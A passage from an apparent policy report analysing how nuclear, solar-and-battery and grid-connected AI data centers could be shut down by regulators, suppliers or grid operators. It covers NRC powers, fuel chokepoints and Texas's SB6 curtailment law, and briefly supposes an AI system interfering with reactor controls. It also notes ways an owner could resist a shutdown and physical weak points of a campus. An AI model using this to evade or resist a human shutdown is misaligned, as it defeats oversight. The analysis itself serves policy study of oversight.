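Kairos Power cools its reactors with molten salt. Its first plant for Google, Hermes 2 in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, would produce 50 MW. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's federal power company, will buy the electricity and put it on its own grid. X-energy's helium-cooled reactors produce 80 MW each. Amazon has invested in the company and is backing a plant near Richland, Washington, that starts with four reactors and could grow to 12. Energy Northwest, a public power agency, would run the plant and feed the regional grid.

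Oklo plans up to 16 reactors of 75 MW each in Pike County, Ohio. The site is well over an hour's drive from Meta's main Ohio campus, so the reactors would support Meta's data centers in the region through the PJM grid. TerraPower's 345 MW design can store heat in molten salt and use it to raise output to 500 MW for several hours. Meta has agreed to support two of these reactors and has rights to the power from up to six more. TerraPower is building the first one in Wyoming for a utility, not Meta. In September 2026, World Nuclear News reported that Bechtel, a large engineering contractor, was stepping away from a TerraPower project.

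Fermi America is the clearest case of a developer that wants reactors to power its own campus. Its site near Amarillo, Texas, would have 11 GW of private generation from gas, solar, batteries and four large Westinghouse reactors. It applied to the NRC for permission in 2025 and aimed to start the first reactor in 2032. In December 2025, a prospective first tenant withdrew from a $150 million funding agreement. The schedule looks optimistic, because the first US reactor of this type, at Vogtle in Georgia, took about ten years to build. Until the first reactor starts, any computers at Amarillo would have to run on gas or grid power.

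No developer has finished building a reactor for its own campus. Thomas counted about 2 GW of self-built on-site power in mid-2026, and the operating sites all ran on gas. Talen and Amazon are also studying small reactors near Talen's plants, but Talen's chief executive, Mac McFarland, estimated they were 11 to 15 years away.

### Refueling

A conventional reactor has to stop every 18 to 24 months for new fuel. Operators lower its power, disconnect the generator and let the reactor cool for a day or so. Crews unbolt the steel lid of the reactor vessel and flood the space above the vessel with water, which blocks radiation. A crane then lifts out about a third of the fuel bundles, moves the others to new positions and lowers fresh ones into the gaps. The used bundles go into a deep pool.

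Refueling takes only part of the shutdown. Mechanics and inspectors also use it to reach pumps, valves and pipes that are too hot or radioactive to approach while the reactor runs. They look for cracks, repair the turbine and test the emergency equipment. A plant often brings in 1,000 or more temporary workers. Many are specialists who travel from plant to plant in spring and fall, when electricity demand is low and owners schedule most of this work.

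Susquehanna refuels one of its two reactors each spring. The 2026 shutdown took 42 days, slightly longer than planned. During the 2025 shutdown of the other reactor, crews found that it needed extra repairs. Talen Energy (2025) told investors that these added just over three weeks and about $20 million.

If those workers refused to come, the reactor would still run for the rest of its 18-to-24-month fuel cycle. Operators could then stretch the old fuel for several more weeks at gradually falling power. Refusing to refuel a reactor would therefore take effect about as slowly as refusing to overhaul the gas engines in Shackelford County, but the final loss of power would be more sudden, because the whole reactor would stop at once, while the engines would stop one at a time.

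### The fuel supply

Reactor fuel starts as uranium ore. A mill concentrates it, and a chemical plant turns it into a gas. Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, the form that splits most easily, so an enrichment plant spins the gas in centrifuges to raise that share to between 3% and 5%. A fabrication plant makes the enriched uranium into ceramic pellets and seals them in metal tubes, which it assembles into bundles designed for a particular reactor. Owners order the bundles well over a year in advance.

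Few companies enrich uranium or make reactor fuel. The United States has one large commercial enrichment plant, in New Mexico, and three plants that make fuel for ordinary power reactors. A government could hold up a delivery at any of these plants. But one load of fuel for a 1 GW reactor fits on roughly a dozen trucks, whereas Jupiter would need about 460 trucks of liquefied gas every day. A reactor owner who expected trouble could buy a spare load and store it on site.

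Many of the newer designs would be more exposed to limits on fuel supply. The reactors from Oklo, TerraPower, X-energy and Kairos are designed for uranium enriched to between 5% and 20%. Russia was the only commercial supplier until the United States banned Russian uranium in 2024, with some exceptions through 2027. An American company, Centrus, has since made small amounts in Ohio. The federal government owns much of the material that could be made into more of this fuel, so for the next few years it will strongly influence which of these reactors get it. It could delay a new reactor by withholding fuel, but that wouldn't stop one that already has a full load.

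### The people in the control room

Only NRC-licensed operators and supervised trainees may work a reactor's controls. A plant with one running reactor must have at least two senior operators and two operators on every shift, with a licensed operator at the controls at all times. Candidates usually train for 18 months to two years and practice in a full-size simulator of their plant's control room before taking the licensing exam.

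A reactor operator's license covers only the plant it was issued for. If a crew walked out, the owner couldn't lawfully replace it with operators from another plant until they had trained and qualified at the new one. Five or six crews normally share the shifts, so even one reactor needs at least 20 to 24 licensed people.

Operators who believe the reactor is unsafe have the authority and the duty to shut it down, and they don't need a manager's permission. When they press a button or turn a switch, control rods enter the core within a few seconds and absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. The turbine shuts down too, and the plant stops supplying electricity. The fuel still needs cooling because it gives off about 7% of its full-power heat at first and less than 1% after a day, but that heat can't run the computers.

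Workers at a gas plant could also stop their machines within minutes, but nuclear rules give that decision to individually licensed people who can lose their license if they ignore a danger. An owner would find it hard to keep a reactor running against the judgment of everyone on the shift.

But the danger has to be nuclear. An operator's license does not require any judgment about a customer's computers. An operator could physically shut down a healthy reactor because of a report about a misbehaving AI model, but would probably quickly be fired for it.

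### Why one reactor is not enough

A reactor that shuts down for 42 days every two years is unavailable about 6% of the time, even if nothing breaks. That falls short of the 99% reliability that Meta accepts for many of its AI data centers. A campus with a single reactor therefore needs another power source that can supply it for at least six weeks.

Batteries can't replace 1 GW for 42 days, and diesel would be very difficult. The campus would need about 1 million megawatt-hours, or around 70 million gallons of diesel. The realistic choices are a grid connection, a second reactor, or a gas plant with a pipeline that can supply 200 million cubic feet a day. A developer who chooses gas has to build nearly the whole gas plant as well as the reactor, and the campus depends on the pipeline again every time the reactor stops.

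Unplanned shutdowns can be worse because nobody can schedule around them. Howland (2026), in *PSEG Power plans 200-MW nuclear uprate as company eyes data center deals*, reports that one reactor at the Salem plant in New Jersey faces an extended shutdown because of degraded equipment. The plant's owner was discussing data center deals at the time.

In the argument over Susquehanna, AEP and Exelon said that Amazon's campus would still need the grid if the reactors went down. Talen answered that the second reactor would be the backup. Talen had a good point about refueling for a campus of 480 MW, or even 960 MW, since each reactor can produce about 1,240 MW and they refuel in different years.

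By a rough calculation, a campus powered by two reactors would be without power for about 23 hours a year, compared with about six for the US grid. This assumes that either reactor can carry the whole campus, that each needs a 42-day refueling every second year, and that each has a 2% chance (an illustrative figure) of being out for some other reason at any given moment. For 42 days a year, the campus would depend on a single reactor and lose power for an average of 2% of that time, or 20 hours. During the other 323 days, both would have to fail at once, which adds about three hours. The real figure would be higher, because both reactors depend on the same grid connections and could stop together.

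The two-reactor argument no longer holds under the new contract. If Amazon takes the full 1,920 MW, it will be about 680 MW short whenever one reactor is shut down for refueling. McFarland told investors that Talen's other plants could fill the gap, but their power would have to come over the grid.

Small reactors ease the problem. Oklo's 16 units in Ohio could shut down one at a time, each removing only 6% of total output. X-energy and Kairos plan to refuel their reactors while they run, adding balls of fuel at the top or bottom and removing used ones at the other end. Both designs would still have to stop for inspections and repairs, and they would need a steadier supply of fresh fuel unless the owner kept a stock.

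### How the NRC shut down Peach Bottom

At Southaven, xAI kept its turbines running while the NAACP argued in court that they were illegal. The NRC, by contrast, can shut down a reactor before its owner gets a hearing, by suspending the license with immediate effect. It can do this if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the owner deliberately broke the rules. The owner can request a hearing and a quick ruling that the order lacks adequate evidence, but the order normally stays in force in the meantime.

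The best-known example is Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in southeastern Pennsylvania. On March 24, 1987, the NRC received a report that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Its investigators soon heard that this had gone on for a long time, on several shifts, and that supervisors had known or taken part. Operators had also played video games and read magazines when they should have been watching the instruments.

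On March 31, a week after the report, the NRC ordered the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, to stop operating it. Unit 2 was already down for refueling and had to stay down. Unit 3 was running, and the company had 36 hours to bring it to a cold shutdown, in which the cooling water is below its boiling point. The unit stopped producing electricity well before the 36 hours were up.

The NRC acted because it could no longer trust the people at the controls. There had been no accident, and it hadn't found that any equipment was about to fail. The NRC thought the company's first plan put too much blame on the operators and too little on management. The company then replaced senior executives, retrained the crews and reorganized the plant. In 1988 the NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million for the company and smaller ones for 33 individual operators. It let Unit 2 restart in April 1989, more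 than two years after the order, and Unit 3 followed late that year.

The NRC can move this fast partly because it watches reactors closely. It stations inspectors at each plant, where they have offices and free access to the control room. In Mississippi, by contrast, xAI added turbines without telling the state beforehand. Inspectors don't catch everything, though. Peach Bottom had them too, but the sleeping continued until someone reported it.

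Philadelphia Electric's customers had power throughout because other plants on the grid replaced what was lost. Microsoft would also keep its power if the NRC closed Crane, as would Meta if the NRC closed one of Vistra's plants. Such an order would stop computers only at a campus that took its power directly from the reactor and had no adequate backup. Fermi America's planned gas plants could keep many of its computers running even if the NRC closed all four reactors.

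The NRC also needs a reason within its job of protecting people from radiation and keeping nuclear material secure. It would have a strong case for closing a plant if an AI system had interfered with the plant's controls, but the order would be hard to defend in court if the AI had done something dangerous elsewhere and the reactor was safe.

### Fewer operators and longer-lived fuel

The NRC based its staffing rules on large reactors that need people to respond when something goes wrong. Many new reactors are meant to cool themselves without pumps or human action, and their developers argue that these designs need fewer staff. The NRC has accepted part of this argument. It approved a plan by NuScale, a developer of small reactors, for three licensed operators to run up to 12 reactors from one control room.

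The NRC has also written separate rules, called Part 53, for advanced reactors. The version it proposed in October 2024 would let some plants use operators without individual NRC licenses if the reactor can stay safe after an accident without human help. The plant's owner would train and test these operators. At least one would still have to monitor the reactor continuously and be able to shut it down immediately. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months and to decide on each application for a new reactor within 18 months.

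Developers of microreactors, which produce up to a few tens of megawatts, want to operate many sites from one distant control center, with software making routine adjustments. Remote operation could make a campus easier to stop from outside, because the person able to shut down the reactor would work elsewhere, possibly for a different company. It could also make the campus harder to stop if anyone there could cut the communication link and leave the reactor running. A regulator could prevent that by requiring the reactor to shut down when it loses contact for more than a set time. Developers would dislike this rule because a broken cable could then cut the campus's power.

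Some of these reactors would also run for much longer on one load of fuel. Westinghouse says its 5 MW eVinci would run for at least eight years, and Radiant plans a 1 MW unit that would run for five. The US Navy's newest attack submarines already carry enough fuel for the ship's whole life, about 33 years, but they use weapons-grade uranium, which no private company can buy for a power plant.

A campus with long-lived reactors could run for most of a decade without fuel deliveries, far longer than any gas plant could. For now this is practical only at small sites, because a 1 GW campus would need 200 of the Westinghouse units. The campus would also depend on cooling equipment, turbines and electrical gear that wear out long before the fuel runs out.

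### Reactors without an NRC license

The Energy and Defense Departments can authorize certain reactors without an NRC license, as they have for decades with research and naval reactors. In 2025 the Trump administration began extending this practice to private developers. That August, the Energy Department chose 11 reactor projects from ten companies, including Oklo, for a program in which it approves the designs and oversees safety. The Army has a separate program to put small reactors on its bases.

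In May 2025, Trump ordered the Energy Department to designate AI data centers at its sites as critical defense facilities where appropriate, and to use reactors to power them. The department has offered land for AI data centers at four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. A data center there could sit next to a reactor that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had never licensed.

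The Energy Department could order such a reactor to shut down, and might do it faster than the NRC, because it would also be the landlord and might be a customer. But it would have more reasons than the NRC to keep the reactor running, because it is also lending money to restart Crane, promoting new reactors and trying to speed up AI. Mississippi's treatment of xAI shows that the power to stop a plant is of little use when the officials who hold it want the plant to run.

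Congress has dealt with this conflict before. Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics said it was too lenient with the industry, and Congress split it up and gave the safety work to the NRC. The new programs again combine the two jobs for a small group of reactors. Most of these are test reactors, and a company that wants to sell power from a commercial fleet will normally still need an NRC license. However, the May 2025 orders require the NRC to speed up its review of designs that the other two departments have already tested, so their decisions could affect reactors that neither controls.

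## A solar and battery site in Nevada, and what a renewable island needs

Unlike a reactor, which can run for a year or more between fuel deliveries, a solar farm never needs one. In Sparks, Nevada, Crusoe runs small AI data centers on solar panels and used electric car batteries, with the public grid as backup. The site is on the campus of Redwood Materials, which recycles these batteries and reuses the ones that still hold enough charge.

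### Seven months in Sparks

Holbrook and colleagues describe the site as 12 MW of solar and 63 megawatt-hours (MWh) of batteries. Redwood Materials says it took just under four months to build. The companies use the 12 MW figure for the whole system, so it may be the output of the batteries rather than the solar array. Latitude Media reports that the array covers 20 acres, which would hold only about 5 MW at a typical density.

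In March 2026, Crusoe (2026) reported that the system had been available 99.2% of the time over seven months. At that rate it would be down about 70 hours a year, compared with about six for the average US grid at 99.93%. The seven months included December, when the days are shortest, so this was a fair test of the panels. With the grid as backup, Crusoe's cloud service reached 99.9%, or about nine hours of downtime a year. When the site opened, Crusoe (2025) called its data centers "off-grid". The 2026 announcement doesn't give the share of electricity that came from the grid.

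The site also had a small load. Latitude Media put it at about 1 MW at launch, which full batteries could carry for 63 hours. Crusoe is now adding 20 modules to the original four, which will give the site nearly seven times the computing. Fast Company Middle East's *Fast, modular, and solar-powered* reports that Redwood deliberately built more solar than it needed and probably won't add any. If the load also rises sevenfold, the batteries will last nine hours, less than a winter night. Even 12 MW of panels would average only about 3 MW over a year, so the larger site would get more than half of its electricity from the grid.

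*AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (Reinhardt, 2025) proposes testing off-grid AI at 1 MW for several months, then at 10 MW and 100 MW, with engineers deliberately causing faults at each size. Steven Reinhardt works at XFR, a company that develops software for off-grid AI sites. The Sparks site has roughly completed the 1 MW test, though with the grid as backup.

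### Sizing a 1 GW island

The table shows what a data center with a constant 1 GW load would need to run on solar and batteries alone. The capacity factor is a plant's average output over a year as a share of its maximum. The land figure uses a density from a study by Newkirk and colleagues, and the other assumptions are round numbers for a sunny part of the United States.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
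|---|---|---|
| Electricity used per day | Constant 1,000 MW, including cooling | 24 GWh |
| Solar needed, averaged over a year | 25% capacity factor, no losses | 4 GW |
| Solar needed with battery losses | Batteries supply 16 hours a day and lose 15% of what they take in | 4.5 GW |
| Solar needed in winter | A normal winter day yields two thirds of the yearly average | 6.7 GW |
| Solar needed to recover from bad weather | About 20% more panels | 8 GW |
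| Storage for the night | 16 hours at full load | 16 GWh |
| Extra storage for cloudy weather | Three days at a third of normal winter output | 40 GWh |
| Land for the panels | 4.17 acres per MW | 52 square miles |

The extra 20% of panels would refill the 40 GWh reserve in about nine days of normal winter weather. If a second storm came sooner, the operators would have to switch off some computers. The panels would cover more than twice the area of Manhattan, and the batteries would store nearly 900 times as much energy as those in Sparks. Redwood receives about 20 GWh of batteries a year, so collecting enough would take almost three years even if it could reuse every one.

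S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) sizes a similar system for a 627 MW data center in West Texas at 2,705 MW of solar and 903 MW of ten-hour batteries. For a 1 GW data center, that scales to 4.3 GW of solar and 14 GWh of storage, close to the table's figures before the allowance for winter and storms. S&P Global acknowledges that its system would fall short during several days of cloud, or if snow stayed on the panels.

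At S&P Global's prices, the 8 GW of panels and 56 GWh of batteries would cost about $21 billion. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a gas plant for 1 GW of computers would cost about $5 billion. The $16 billion difference equals about 16 to 19 months of the rent those computers could earn. The solar plant would save only a few hundred million dollars a year on gas at recent US prices.

### Why the last few percent cost so much

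Most of that storage would sit full for much of the year, held in reserve for storms. In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) modeled off-grid solar across the United States for a data center that has to run 99% of the time. They found that cost depends much more on the worst five days of weather than on the year's total sunshine. A site in western Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get about the same sunlight over a year, but power costs 21 cents per kilowatt-hour at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California site.

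In West Texas, their cost is 27 to 33 cents per kilowatt-hour, at least twice S&P Global's 13 cents for solar and more than four times its 6 cents for gas. The reserve for bad weather probably explains much of the gap between the solar estimates. An AI company could afford either price, since its computers can rent for well over a dollar per kilowatt-hour used.

A backup generator is a much cheaper way to get through a storm. In December 2024, researchers from the payments company Stripe and two energy firms, Paces and Scale Microgrids, studied off-grid solar with gas backup. pv magazine USA's *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models* (2024) reports that a system with 44% solar cost nearly the same as one running only on gas. A 90% solar system cost more, but less than Microsoft's power from the restarted reactor at Three Mile Island. The researchers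 found room for 1,200 GW of such systems in the Southwest, all near gas pipelines. Scale Microgrids builds this kind of system, so it had an interest in the result.

Farther north, the backup has to be bigger. A Finnish study found that a data center there would need wind and solar capacity about seven times its demand, and a backup plant able to carry the whole load. LUT University (2026) estimates the cost at €103 to €121 per megawatt-hour. If the data center could cut about 10% of its demand at the right times, generation would cost 15% to 24% less.

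Cheaper storage is another way to get through long gaps. Crusoe has ordered 12 GWh of iron-air batteries from Form Energy, according to ESS News' *Second-life EV batteries get tick from US data center operator*. These batteries store energy by rusting iron and turning the rust back into metal. They are designed to discharge over about four days, so the order could supply about 120 MW for that long.

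Newkirk and colleagues argue that solar is still the best choice in most places because it is quick to build. They assume solar takes two years and a gas turbine plant about four, and they count the rent a company loses while it waits. On those assumptions, solar is cheapest in 85% of US locations, or about 55% if the gas plant takes three years. But they didn't model piston engines, which developers are buying because turbines take so long. VoltaGrid had generators running at Colossus 1 within months, and OpenAI's gas-powered campus in Shackelford County could start within about two years of breaking ground. The study makes a good case against waiting for a large turbine, but it doesn't show that solar is faster than the gas plants developers are building.

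### Inertia and fault current

An off-grid solar site also lacks the heavy spinning machines that steady an ordinary power system. When a generator in such a system fails, the rotors of the others make up the shortfall for a few seconds, which gives their engines time to burn more fuel. The rotors slow slightly as they do this, so the frequency drops below 60 hertz (cycles per second).

The drop is easy to estimate. Suppose the rotors at a 1 GW plant hold 4,000 megawatt-seconds of energy, a typical amount, and a 100 MW generator fails. The frequency at first falls by

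60 × 100 ÷ (2 × 4,000) = 0.75 hertz per second.

With a tenth of the stored energy, the frequency would fall by 7.5 hertz per second. Protective equipment usually starts disconnecting machines once the frequency is a few hertz away from 60, so the plant would have less than half a second to respond.

Solar panels and batteries have no rotors, and they supply alternating current only through inverters. Most inverters at solar farms are grid-following: they measure the grid's voltage and feed in current to match. If the grid disappears, they have nothing to match, so they shut down. A grid-forming inverter sets the voltage and frequency itself. When demand jumps, it draws more power from a battery within milliseconds, which serves much the same purpose as a rotor's inertia. Batteries can also smooth the swings in power demand from AI training, as they do at Colossus 1.

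Short circuits are harder for inverters to handle, because breakers need a surge of current to open. Holbrook and colleagues say that engines and turbines briefly supply five to ten times their normal current during a fault, while inverters supply only about 1.2 to 2 times, because their electronics limit the current to avoid damage. A breaker set to trip at five times normal current would never get enough current to open. A damaged cable could then overheat, or the inverters could shut down and black out the whole site.

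Synchronous condensers, which VoltaGrid uses alongside its gas engines, solve both problems. The site's own electricity keeps them spinning. They add inertia, and during a fault they can deliver a large current for long enough for a breaker to open. Engineers can also install protection that doesn't need a large surge to detect a fault, for example by comparing the current at the two ends of a cable.

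A site could run entirely on direct current, which panels, batteries and chips all use. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that this would cut energy costs by an average of 18%. Without alternating current, the site would have no frequency to hold steady, but it would still have to control its voltage and interrupt faults, and some of the protective equipment isn't yet on the market.

### Google's wind, solar and battery projects in Texas

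Google is putting renewable power next to its data centers on a much larger scale than Crusoe has in Sparks. It is developing a campus near Haskell, Texas, with on-site batteries from Intersect, a renewable energy developer. CoStar's *Batteries, on-site power plants may accelerate launch of new data centers* (2026) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed in December 2025 to buy Intersect for $4.75 billion. In June 2026, the two companies announced the Meitner Energy Center in the Texas Panhandle, where a new data center will have more than 1 GW of wind, solar, batteries and gas, according to Patel (2026) in POWER Magazine.

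Holbrook and colleagues say that Google's large renewable sites remain connected to the grid. That connection replaces most of the expensive equipment in the sizing table, because the grid can supply power during a storm and buy the surplus on a sunny day. The grid also provides inertia and fault current. But the connection leaves Google's computers subject to ERCOT's orders at sites such as its Goodnight campus. A 265.5 MW wind farm there offsets part of a 525 MW grid load, and ERCOT can still order that load reduced.

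### How someone could stop a solar-powered campus

New Mexico's officials delayed Project Jupiter by holding up an air permit and a pipeline route. A campus that runs only on solar and batteries needs neither, and once it is working, no supplier can stop it by withholding fuel. Newkirk and colleagues expect the panels to last 25 years and the batteries about 13, so refusing to sell spare parts would take a long time to have much effect.

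Gas backup would give the pipeline company some control, but how much would depend on the weather and the site's share of solar power. At a site that gets 90% of its power from solar, closing the valve during a sunny week might not stop any computers. At a site that gets 44%, it would probably stop most of them every night. An owner who wanted to resist a shutdown could build more panels, or store diesel for the few days a year when the site needed backup.

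Bad weather wouldn't necessarily stop the computers either. On the cloudy winter days in the sizing table, the panels would still produce enough to supply about 400 MW around the clock. An owner willing to switch off more than half of the computers could keep the rest running until the clouds cleared.

Officials would have their best chance to act before construction, as in New Mexico. A developer has to assemble 52 square miles of land, probably from many owners, and may need zoning approval or a lease of public land. It then spends about two years installing millions of panels where satellites can see them.

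The finished site would be difficult to guard, but damaging the panels would be a slow way to shut it down. Each group of panels supplies only a small part of the power, and full batteries could run all the computers for 56 hours without sun. To stop the computers at once, someone would have to cut the connection between the batteries and the data halls, which is a much smaller target than the panels.

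The inverters are another weak point, because all the power at an alternating-current site passes through them and their manufacturers can often reach them over the internet. In November 2024, someone in China remotely disabled solar inverters in the United States and other countries, which led to a dispute between two suppliers. Reinhardt warns that the control links between devices at such sites are inherently insecure. An owner could disconnect the inverters from the internet, but would then have to send technicians to update thousands of them by hand.

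## Texas: the state's power to switch off data centers in a grid emergency

Google's Goodnight campus in the Texas Panhandle will take part of its power from the grid, and Texas can order that part shut off in an emergency. The legislature created this power in June 2025 through Senate Bill 6, a law on large electricity customers. According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), ERCOT, the operator of the main Texas grid, expected demand to grow by 130 to 150 GW by 2030, compared with a 2024 peak of 86 GW. Legislators were also thinking of the February 2021 freeze, when some industrial sites kept power while homes lost it, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*.

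The law, nicknamed the "kill switch", does not address how AI behaves. Its four stated aims are to divide the cost of power lines, keep the grid reliable, make demand forecasts more credible and have large customers share in outages. If an AI model did something dangerous on a day when Texas had plenty of electricity, ERCOT would have the equipment to cut off the data center's grid power, but no grounds under this law to do so.

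### What the law allows

The law has four provisions for reducing a data center's demand. The 30-minute figure in the table comes from rules that the state utility commission (PUCT) wrote later.

| Provision | Who it covers | When ERCOT can use it | What the customer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered outages | Customers that connect to high-voltage lines after 2025, except critical ones | When supply is so short that ERCOT is ordering outages | Accept disconnection |
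| Backup generators | New or expanding customers above 75 MW that can supply at least half their own demand | After ERCOT has used all the reserves it can buy, except those that steady the frequency | Run the generators or cut demand |
| Co-location | New customers above 75 MW that share an existing power plant's connection | During an emergency or when ERCOT expects one | Cut demand within 30 minutes |
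| Paid reductions | Volunteers of at least 75 MW | When ERCOT expects an emergency, with 24 hours' notice | Cut demand until the emergency ends |

Before connecting a new customer, the local utility must install any equipment it needs to cut that customer off during an ordered outage. The text of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* sets no minimum customer size for this requirement, and the law firm Butler Snow reads it the same way in *Texas legislature adopts new law regarding large load interconnection and operation*. News reports usually say the requirement applies above 75 MW. Data center companies lobbied for 24 hours' notice before any disconnection, but the law guarantees that notice only to customers who are paid to cut their demand voluntarily.

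ERCOT will probably use the first provision rarely. Before the law passed, it had ordered outages across its grid only four times, in 1989, 2006, 2011 and 2021.

The second provision depends on disclosure by large customers, who must tell their utility about backup generators that can carry at least half of the site's demand and can't send power to the grid. The utility passes this information to ERCOT. A site whose generators can carry only 45% of its demand falls outside the provision, although ERCOT could still disconnect it during ordered outages.

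The co-location provision is meant to stop a data center from taking over a power plant that other customers rely on. It covers plants already registered with ERCOT as stand-alone generators on September 1, 2025. ERCOT has 120 days to study a proposed arrangement, and the PUCT then has 60 days to approve it, reject it or attach conditions. If the PUCT misses that deadline, the arrangement counts as approved.

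### How ERCOT would carry out a shutdown

ERCOT can't safely cut off every large data center at once. When a lot of demand disappears suddenly, generators across the grid speed up and the frequency rises, which can trip other equipment. Vegas, Rickerson and Seely (2025), in *Update on ERCOT Interim Process for Net Metering Arrangement Study Details*, describe how ERCOT's control room might handle 12 GW of large customers as reserves run down:

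1. ERCOT calls on the paid volunteers a day ahead.
2. It divides the other large customers into six blocks of 2,000 MW and starts with those that need the most warning. A site that takes 30 or 60 minutes to shut down has to start before the emergency officially begins.
3. It leaves ten minutes between blocks so that the frequency can recover. Sites that can stop within five minutes go later.
4. If the shortage continues after all six blocks are off, ERCOT orders outages that also affect homes and ordinary businesses.

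The first block would go off about 50 minutes before the last. Trying to stop all of the state's AI data centers in the same minute by opening their breakers would risk a blackout. Ricardo de Azevedo, whose company sells backup power to data centers, said in *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* (Webb, 2026) that losing 2.6 GW at once in West Texas could take down the whole region.

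Data centers can also cause this problem by accident. When lightning hits a power line and the voltage dips, their protective equipment switches them to backup power within milliseconds. In July 2026 the PUCT voted 5-0 to require them to stay connected through brief disturbances, and a data center that trips offline could now be ordered to disconnect. The rule covers sites that ERCOT cleared to start up on or after November 15, 2025. A bitcoin industry group told Webb that compliance would cost its members $500,000 to $1 million per MW. An AI company could earn that back in about two to five weeks of rent.

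### The Goodnight order

Goodnight was the first test of the co-location rules. *Google's Goodnight Data Centers* (Trinetti, 2026) describes a plan for six buildings and about 1 GW of IT capacity, which Crusoe developed before Google took control of the main site. Two data centers there, of 265 MW and 260 MW, share a grid connection with a 265.5 MW wind farm that opened in 2024. For billing, ERCOT counts only the difference between what the data centers use and what the wind farm produces.

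The PUCT approved the first data center in April 2026. Webb (2026), in *Texas regulators let data center tap existing wind farm*, reports that one regulator called the arrangement the "first of its kind" on the state's main grid. The PUCT required that data center to be able to cut 265.5 MW within 30 minutes. In late July it approved the second with a similar condition, which brought the total the campus must be able to cut to 525.5 MW, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*. ERCOT can therefore order the campus to cut almost twice as much power as the wind farm can make.

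Crusoe, the wind farm, and Ensign Infrastructure, which had taken over the second data center, called this double-counting. They argued that the law was meant only to replace what the grid loses when an existing plant starts serving a data center. The grid could lose at most 265.5 MW at Goodnight, and the first data center already had to give up that much.

The PUCT answered that the second data center would use the wind power if just the first one stopped. The table shows the flow through the shared connection in each case, calculated from the sizes of the three facilities.

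| | Wind farm at full output | No wind |
|---|---|---|
| Both data centers running | Campus takes 259.5 MW from the grid | Campus takes 525 MW from the grid |
| Only the 265 MW data center stops | Grid receives 5.5 MW | Campus takes 260 MW from the grid |
| Both data centers stop | Grid receives 265.5 MW | No flow |

The PUCT's reasoning holds on a windy day, when the grid gets the wind farm's full output back only if both data centers stop. The developers had a better case on a calm day, when the wind farm produces nothing but both data centers must still shut down. Ensign complained that the rules gave ERCOT a large emergency service for free. But ERCOT worried more broadly that if a data center only had to cut its load to match its generator, a developer could pair a huge data center with a tiny generator and keep most of the load running through an emergency.

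The developers also pointed out that the law protects "dispatchable" capacity, meaning plants whose output operators can raise when needed, which excludes wind farms. The law makes that protection mandatory only for dispatchable plants, but it separately lets the PUCT require a co-located customer to reduce its load.

Crusoe also objected that shutting down within 30 minutes would damage its equipment. Latitude Media's *How a Crusoe Google campus became Texas co location test case* quotes the company's warning of "cascading hardware failures across server clusters" and lost computing work, and reports its request for at least an hour. The PUCT decided that the grid's needs came first and that the developers had accepted this risk in return for a faster connection, but it asked ERCOT to give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable".

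Crusoe's claim about lost work is hard to accept for AI training, where the software has to handle interruptions anyway. An orderly shutdown over half an hour is also much less disruptive than a sudden power failure, which any data center must be able to survive. Utility Dive reports that the order lets an operator volunteer to respond within ten minutes. An operator might choose this because ERCOT expects to call on slow sites more often than fast ones.

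If the second data center doesn't reduce its load in time, the order provides for disconnecting it with a breaker. The conditions also bind future owners, and the PUCT will review those conditions in three to five years.

### What would keep running

A data center can obey ERCOT without turning off any computers. Latitude Media reports that Goodnight can either slow its computers or switch to backup power, and the law gives customers with large backup generators the same choice. Both options free up power for the grid, which is the law's only purpose. But diesel generators usually have legal limits on their running hours, and the law doesn't waive them, so a site that relies on diesel might eventually have to stop.

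Goodnight's developers also plan 933 MW of off-grid gas turbines on the same campus. White & Case describes the turbines as under construction, but in late September Trinetti called the plant "proposed" and said its permit and water supply were unresolved. The plant has pipeline space reserved from December 2026.

With the turbines and the 525 MW from the shared connection, the campus would have 1,458 MW. That is about what 1 GW of computers would need on a hot Texas day, if cooling adds as much as Pandey and colleagues estimate for Stargate Frontier. An ERCOT order would then cut off the shared connection, which is 36% of the supply, and leave the turbines running. If the wiring between the buildings allowed it, Google could choose which computers got the remaining power and keep its most important models online.

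ERCOT can't disconnect a fully off-grid campus like OpenAI's in Shackelford County. The co-location review also doesn't cover a new plant that a developer builds for itself. EdgeConneX, a data center developer, argued that a fully islanded site shouldn't count as "interconnecting" under that part of the law (Texas Register, 2026). To stop such a site, Texas would have to act against its air permit or gas supply, or leave it to federal agencies with their own emergency powers.

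### Whether the law pushes developers off the grid

White & Case suggests that mandatory 30-minute shutdowns could encourage developers to build long-lasting energy storage and fully islanded microgrids. Chris Talley, co-founder of the company GridTracker, wrote on LinkedIn that a site like Goodnight now "essentially requires full backup capacity". Talley later told Utility Dive that this meant enough to run off-grid for a meaningful period, but called it an "untested assumption". The next test may be the Comanche Peak nuclear plant, where Vistra and Amazon have applied to build a data center campus.

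Being switched off costs too little to explain a move off the grid. At the rents Thomas reports, shutting down Goodnight's 525 MW for three days would cost at most about $50 million. A private plant to replace that supply would cost around $2 billion, based on Holbrook and colleagues' estimate of $5 billion per GW of IT capacity.

The wait for a connection is a much stronger motive, as Cleanview's estimate for Colossus 1 suggests. xAI, Meta and Oracle have also turned to private gas plants in states where Senate Bill 6 doesn't apply.

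Maria Faconti, a lawyer who advises energy companies in Texas, told Inside Climate News in 2025 that the law hadn't slowed development "by any means". She said this before the PUCT had finished the rules, and development could continue even if developers moved off the grid. But by mid-2026 ERCOT was handling more than 233 GW of requests from large customers, so many developers still wanted a grid connection.

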